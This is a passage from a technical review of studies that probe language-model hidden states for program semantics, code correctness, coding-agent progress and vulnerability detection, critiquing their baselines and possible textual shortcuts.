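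Probes with two hidden layers scored 77.3% when predicting the state two instructions ahead, compared with 75.6% for assuming that the robot's state would not change. Jin and Rinard take this as a sign that the model has information about instructions it has not yet written. That may be right, but near the end of a program, some of the information could come from the final grid in the prompt.

### Are the new labels equally hard?

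The lead over the adversarial version remains when the outputs are blank, but the adversarial labels may be harder to predict from any representation. Four of the five instructions turn the robot under the adversarial meanings, compared with two under the original ones, so a probe that works from a record of the text has to track many more turns. The positions may be easier to predict, since only one instruction moves the robot in either case and the adversarial version has more turns between moves.

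One could add a text baseline by training the same classifier on the starting grid and the list of instructions, once for each set of meanings. If it also did about 9 points worse on the adversarial labels, that would be enough to explain the linear probe's gap. Jin and Rinard did not include this comparison, though they note that some programs are easier to interpret under one set of meanings than the other.

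The small flip gap is a weaker objection than it seems, because a powerful probe could also work out the flipped direction from a hidden state that holds the robot's true direction and starting direction. The gap therefore doesn't measure what share of the score comes from computed states, and we would expect it to shrink as the probe gets larger. The linear probe has the lowest scores of the three, but it also has the largest flip gap and is the most useful for this comparison.

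Jin and Rinard also considered whether the model might recall grids from its training data. The training programs had at least six instructions, so no training output came from a shorter program. Yet the linear probe predicted the robot's position about as accurately after five instructions (60.1%) as after six (60.9%). Recall does seem to help with direction, where accuracy rose from 51.5% after five instructions to 59.9% after six.

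### From grid worlds to ordinary code

It is much harder to change the meaning of ordinary code in this way. If we swapped the meanings of `+` and `-` in Python and reran the programs, some would crash or never finish. The text would also still fit the original meaning better. Programmers choose names like `total` and write comments like "add the tax" to describe what the code does, just as the output grids in the robot experiment came from the original instructions.

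To change a program's meaning fairly, a researcher must know how the rest of the text would have differed. In a synthetic world, the researcher can know this because they control how the text is generated. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) builds on this by using causal models of the data to give probing a formal basis. Nobody has a complete causal model of the code in public repositories, so edits like those of Vasson and colleagues are more practical there.

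The edits could borrow the symmetry of the robot experiment, however. In this loop, `a` is a gatherer and `b` is a most-recent holder:

```python
for p in prices:
    a += p
    b = p
```

Swapping `+=` and `=` swaps the two variables' roles without changing which tokens occur in the program. A baseline that only counts single tokens would therefore score both versions the same, but one that uses longer sequences could still detect `a +=`. If the variable names are neutral and appear equally often in both roles, that sequence alone would no longer favour either answer. A text classifier would need to identify which variable the readout position refers to and match it to the right operator. If a linear probe succeeded where a strong local text baseline failed, it would be much harder to attribute the difference to copied words.

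## Probes that predict whether code is correct or vulnerable

Whether a program passes its tests or contains a vulnerability depends on the whole program, so the search for shortcuts has to extend beyond the text around one variable, which is the natural place to look when predicting that variable's type or role. Long problem descriptions may go with hard problems, a library name can reveal the kind of task and so hint at its difficulty, and comments may mention a bug. The project that a function comes from can also help predict its label. In Devign, the vulnerability dataset that Chiu uses, 51.0% of the FFmpeg functions are labelled "vulnerable", compared with 42.6% of the QEMU functions. A classifier that recognised only the project would have an AUROC of 0.54.

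### Predicting a failure before the model writes any code

Di Cicco's probe, which predicts from the last prompt token whether the model's code will pass, was trained on Qwen3-4B's attempts at LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems in three difficulty tiers. Di Cicco has retitled the paper since an earlier version, and these figures are from the later one:

| Predictor | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
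| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with prompt length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length, logistic regression | 0.657 |
| Prompt length, small neural network | 0.657 |
| Prompt length, gradient boosting | 0.649 |
| Prompt length, random forest | 0.642 |

The paper gives an interval of ±0.008 for the probe, but this comes from 50 splits of the same 444 tasks. For a new set of 444 tasks, a common approximation of AUROC sampling error gives about ±0.035. The probe's lead over prompt length is still far too large to be due to chance.

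The second row uses residualisation, which removes whatever prompt length predicts linearly. For each dimension hⱼ of the hidden state, Di Cicco fits a straight line on the training tasks, with L as the number of tokens in the prompt, and subtracts it:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼL)

Di Cicco then applies the same aⱼ and bⱼ to the test tasks. On the training tasks, no dimension is now correlated with length, and neither is any weighted sum of the dimensions, so the linear probe can't use a straight-line relationship with L.

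The probe might still use a curved relationship with prompt length. Suppose three prompts have 100, 200 and 300 tokens, and a dimension has the values 0, 1 and 0. The best straight line through these points is flat, so residualisation shifts all three values equally, and a probe can still pick out the medium-length prompt. This probably matters little here, because the three non-linear models predicted no better from prompt length than logistic regression did.

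Residualisation can also remove too much. If hard problems have long descriptions, removing length also removes some of the model's information about difficulty. The drop from 0.881 to 0.842 is therefore not a clean measure of how much the probe relied on length.

### Why prompt length is a weak baseline

Di Cicco reports no baseline on the prompt's words or on the difficulty tier. A baseline that uses only length must give the same score to two 400-token prompts, even if one asks for a reversed string and the other for the shortest route through a network. A TF-IDF classifier could learn that "modulo" or "minimum number of operations" is associated with failure.

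The tier could be a strong baseline, as a calculation with invented pass rates illustrates:

| Tier | Share of tasks | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | One third | 80% |
| Medium | One third | 35% |
| Hard | One third | 5% |

The overall pass rate is 40%, as in Di Cicco's data. Ranking tasks by tier alone puts a random passing task above a random failing one 75% of the time and ties them 20% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.75 + 0.20/2 = 0.85. This would match the probe after residualisation. The real pass rates may well be less extreme. Scoring the probe separately within each tier would show how much it depends on the tier, because a predictor that uses only the tier would have an AUROC of 0.5 there.

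A probe that detects difficulty could still help flag tasks that a model is likely to fail. But it wouldn't show that the model has information about the particular code it is about to write, which is the more interesting claim. One could distinguish these explanations by training a second probe on the same hidden states to predict whether a different model passes. If the second probe did as well as the first, difficulty would be the more likely explanation.

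Di Cicco stops each answer after 1,024 tokens, so a task that needs a long answer may be labeled a failure because the code is cut short. The probe could therefore be partly predicting the length of the answer.

Residualising against the prompt's words would not solve the problem. Each training set has about 355 tasks, but there would be thousands of n-grams. With more features than tasks, least squares can usually fit every dimension of the hidden state exactly, leaving no residual for the probe to use. It is more practical to train a text classifier on the same tasks, or to use conditional probing, which measures what the hidden state adds to the text features.

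*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) probes the hidden states of four models as they generate programs. The best probes use a single token and reach an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench. Methods that combine many tokens bring no consistent gain. The probes also reach an F1 of 0.96, but F1 depends heavily on how common the positive label is. Always guessing "positive" gives 0.95 if 90% of the examples are positive. Klassert finds that the probes can transfer to other tasks and domains, although their performance tends to degrade.

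### Does one direction mean "correct"?

If hidden states encode correctness in general, a probe trained on one kind of faulty program should also detect other kinds. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* tests this in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its best method subtracts the average hidden state of the incorrect programs from that of the correct ones, instead of using logistic regression. The result is a "correctness direction", and a program scores higher the further its hidden state lies along it.

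The main test presents four candidate programs for a task, one of them correct, and picks the one with the highest score. Chance is therefore 25%. The study uses two benchmarks, HumanEval, with 164 self-contained problems, and BigCodeBench, with 1,140 tasks that call libraries such as numpy and pandas. It compares directions from several sources:

| Programs used to find the direction | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
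| --- | --- | --- |
| Same benchmark, ordinary failed attempts | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Another benchmark, MBPP+ | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Tasks generated by a language model | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Same benchmark, single-fault pairs | 19.6% | 47.6% |

These are averages over the models, prompts and readout positions. The best choices differ between benchmarks. With a neutral prompt, averaging the hidden states over the whole program gives 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, while using only the last token gives 48% to 54%. On HumanEval, the last token does better.

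The single-fault pairs were supposed to improve the direction. An ordinary failed attempt differs from the correct solution in many ways, such as variable names and algorithm, so the study instead makes one small edit to each correct solution, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b`. It keeps the edited program only if it fails the tests. On held-out single-fault pairs from BigCodeBench, the direction scores the correct program higher 83.3% of the time (chance is 50%), but it does worse than chance on the four-candidate test.

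Part of the loss comes from choosing the wrong layer. Choosing the layer using BigCodeBench's own candidates raises the score from 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. Rewriting the faulty programs with different names and structure barely changes the result. The study concludes that distinguishing a program from a damaged copy of itself is different from judging independent attempts.

Features of the code's text could also explain both results. About 31% of the BigCodeBench edits delete a statement, and others produce odd code such as `if True:`. A direction could separate these pairs by detecting missing or unnatural code, which would help little with a fluent but wrong attempt. The ordinary pairs have a different weakness because they compare the benchmark's own solution with a language model's attempt. If the correct candidate in the test is also the benchmark's solution, a direction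 that detects who wrote the code could do well. Single-fault pairs remove this cue, since both programs start from the same solution.

This explanation fits HumanEval less well, because removing the cue lowers the score there by only about 5 points. A better test would use correct and incorrect programs that the same model wrote for the same task.

### Programs that an agent is still editing

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* applies these probes to agents, which read files, edit code and run tests over dozens of steps. The study collected 22,714 runs by two models on SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro, two benchmarks of software engineering tasks in real codebases. At each point in a run, linear probes predict four properties of the current program: whether it parses or compiles, whether it passes all the benchmark's tests, whether it fails fewer tests than at the start, and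 whether it breaks a test that used to pass.

Here are the AUROCs on SWE-Bench-Pro, with ranges across the two models:

| Property | First layer | Best layer | Best layer after training on Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well formed | 0.73–0.76 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.53–0.56 |
| Passes all tests | 0.59–0.66 | 0.73–0.83 | 0.65–0.77 |
| Fails fewer tests | 0.66–0.74 | 0.72–0.84 | 0.65–0.78 |
| Breaks a test | 0.68–0.71 | 0.75–0.79 | 0.63–0.75 |

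The study has two controls, shuffled labels and transfer between the benchmarks. With shuffled labels, the probes performed at chance, as in Gorgone and Carcassi's study, but this would happen with almost any hidden states.

Transfer between datasets is a more informative test, and the well-formedness probe nearly fails it. This probe also does almost as well after one layer as at its best layer. SWE-Bench-Pro covers several programming languages, while the programs in SWE-Bench-Verified are Python and nearly always parse. If programs in some languages fail to compile more often, a probe could do well on Pro by recognising the language, which would not help on Verified. The study attributes the poor transfer to the different mix of syntax errors, which is compatible with this explanation.

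Probes for the two properties based on passing tests improve by 0.07 to 0.17 between the first layer and the best one, and they transfer much better. This is evidence against the probes relying on very simple cues in the latest tokens. However, a probe could also transfer by using a cue that works on both benchmarks, such as the agent's progress. Before the first edit, the program hasn't changed, so it can't fail fewer tests than at the start or break any. It also normally fails the tests for the problem the agent has to solve.

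If 40% of the hidden states came from before the first edit and half of the later ones had a positive label, a predictor based only on whether the agent had edited anything would have an AUROC of 0.79. These shares are invented, but the example helps in interpreting the scores in the table. The study reports no baseline based on the number of steps, the number of edits or the text of the run. That text includes the results of any tests the agent has run, so a probe might also depend on a copied phrase like "3 failed".

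The study's other main claim is that the probes predict the outcome of future edits. For one model, they predict whether the program will pass its tests 25 steps later with an AUROC of about 0.55 on Verified and 0.65 on Pro. The median run has 52 steps but only two edits, so the program's status often stays the same for many steps, and a probe that detects only the current status can often predict the later one too. Some tasks are also easier than others throughout, which could explain why the AUROC on Pro is still about 0.60 at 50 steps. Testing only cases in which the status changes in between would rule out the first explanation but not the second.

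### Comparing a vulnerable function with its fix

Security researchers can use the fixed version of a vulnerable function as a control, because the project's history contains the function before and after the fix. Such a control is harder to arrange for ordinary correctness. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on such pairs of Python functions with four types of weakness, including SQL injection, and tested them on publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of other types. For the 147 cases in which the fix changed a single function, the measure was how often the probe scored the vulnerable version higher than the fixed one.

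| Model | Probe | Best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.4% | 56.2% |

All five probes beat chance (50%) by a statistically significant margin. The prompts ask the same model whether the function is vulnerable, and the table uses the probability it gives to "yes" relative to "no". The model's written answer is much less useful because it is the same for both versions of the function in 72% to 97% of cases.

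The probe scores higher than the best prompt for every model, but the difference is significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. The comparison also doesn't test whether the probe relies on textual shortcuts. The probe learned from many labelled pairs, while the prompted model had a few examples at most. A text classifier trained on the same pairs would have the same advantage.

Pairing the code from before and after a fix controls for much of the context, because both versions come from the same project and usually have the same purpose, names, libraries and comments. In a linear text classifier, a cue that both versions share adds the same amount to both scores, so only the changes made by the fix can affect which score is higher.

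Those changes are also visible in the text. A fix may add an `if` that rejects bad input, a call to `escape`, or a comment explaining the danger. Such additions may look similar for different types of weakness, so the probes could still rely on them when tested on new types. A TF-IDF classifier trained on Wiryadi's training pairs and tested on the same 147 cases would show how well the text alone identifies the vulnerable version. The paper reports neither this baseline nor one based on length. If 65% of the fixes made the function longer, always choosing the shorter version as the vulnerable one would do about as well as the probes.

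Length could affect these probes directly. For four of the five models, the probe's input is the maximum of each dimension over all the tokens in the function. Extra tokens give each dimension more chances to reach a high value, so the maxima will tend to be larger in the longer version.

### High accuracy on pairs, low accuracy on single functions

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) report a much higher score on pairs of C functions in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*. In their main dataset of 1,618 pairs, the vulnerable version lies further along a "vulnerability direction" in 87% to 88% of held-out pairs. They find this direction by subtracting averages, as in the correctness study. Two other datasets gave similar results, and the average across eight models was between 83% and 86%. But when a linear probe classified functions one at a time, its AUROC was at most 0.648.

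Melo and colleagues conclude that the models encode vulnerability mainly as a comparison between two pieces of code. But the model processes each function separately, so the flaw may simply have a small effect on how each one is encoded. That effect could be enough to rank the two functions in a pair but too small to detect among the differences between unrelated functions. Similarly, the variable-role probes ranked edited pairs well but classified them badly, probably because the two versions shared most of their cues.

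If the scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for both versions, and ρ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair, then

Φ⁻¹(AUROC) = √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(paired accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A paired accuracy of 0.875 gives 1.15 and an AUROC of 0.648 gives 0.38, so ρ would be about 0.89. That is plausible for two versions of the same function. The two published figures come from different classifiers, so this is only an illustration, but word counts could produce the same pattern, because a small fix leaves most of the words in place.

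Length is again a possible cue, but in the other direction, because the vulnerable versions in the main dataset are 20% longer on average. After Melo and colleagues removed the effect of length, the best AUROC for single functions stayed between 0.64 and 0.66, which is good evidence that length doesn't explain that result. The main text gives no length-adjusted score for the pairs, where the unadjusted score is much higher.

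The paired accuracy and the direction also hardly change from layer 3 to layer 23. A direction learned from memory-safety bugs still correctly orders 80% to 84% of the pairs for resource leaks and information disclosure. This could mean that the models have a general concept of vulnerability, or that the direction detects signs of a patch that are common to all kinds of fix. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may partly reflect code changes in general. To test this, they would need comparable pairs from refactoring, which changes code without removing a vulnerability, but they found too few for C.

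The probes were much better at identifying the type of weakness in a vulnerable function, with a median AUROC of 0.877. Vocabulary could help a lot here, because code with a memory error is likely to contain calls such as `memcpy`, and code with an SQL injection is likely to contain a query.

### What word counts achieve on vulnerability data

Chiu's results indicate how well a simple text classifier can do on single C and C++ functions from FFmpeg and QEMU:

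| Features | Random split | Trained on FFmpeg, tested on QEMU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 0.456 | 0.426 |
| Five measures of size and complexity | 0.638 | 0.434 |
| Single tokens | 0.634 | 0.423 |
| Single tokens and adjacent pairs | 0.638 | 0.423 |
| Measures, tokens and pairs | 0.642 | 0.436 |

The scores are average precision, so they can't be compared directly with Melo and colleagues' AUROC of 0.648. On the random split, thousands of token features do no better than five numbers such as line count and brace depth. A vulnerability probe should therefore have to beat both kinds of baseline.

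The random split makes the combined classifier look fairly useful. If a reviewer inspected the 273 functions it ranks highest, about 200 would be vulnerable, compared with 125 in a random selection of that size. On the new project, 45% of the top tenth would be vulnerable, barely more than the 43% in the whole test set.

Project-specific names seem to be part of the problem. When Chiu replaced all identifiers in the QEMU functions with one placeholder, the combined classifier's score rose slightly, from 0.436 to 0.458, although the same change had lowered it on the random split. Outside code, the advantage of Tsatsos's 2026 probes for harmful requests over a text classifier also shrank on prompts from a new source, where familiar wording helps less.

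Wiryadi's probes still beat chance on a different dataset with new types of weakness, a harder test than Chiu's random split. But those functions came in pairs, unlike Chiu's, so it is unclear whether word counts would also fail on Chiu's functions.
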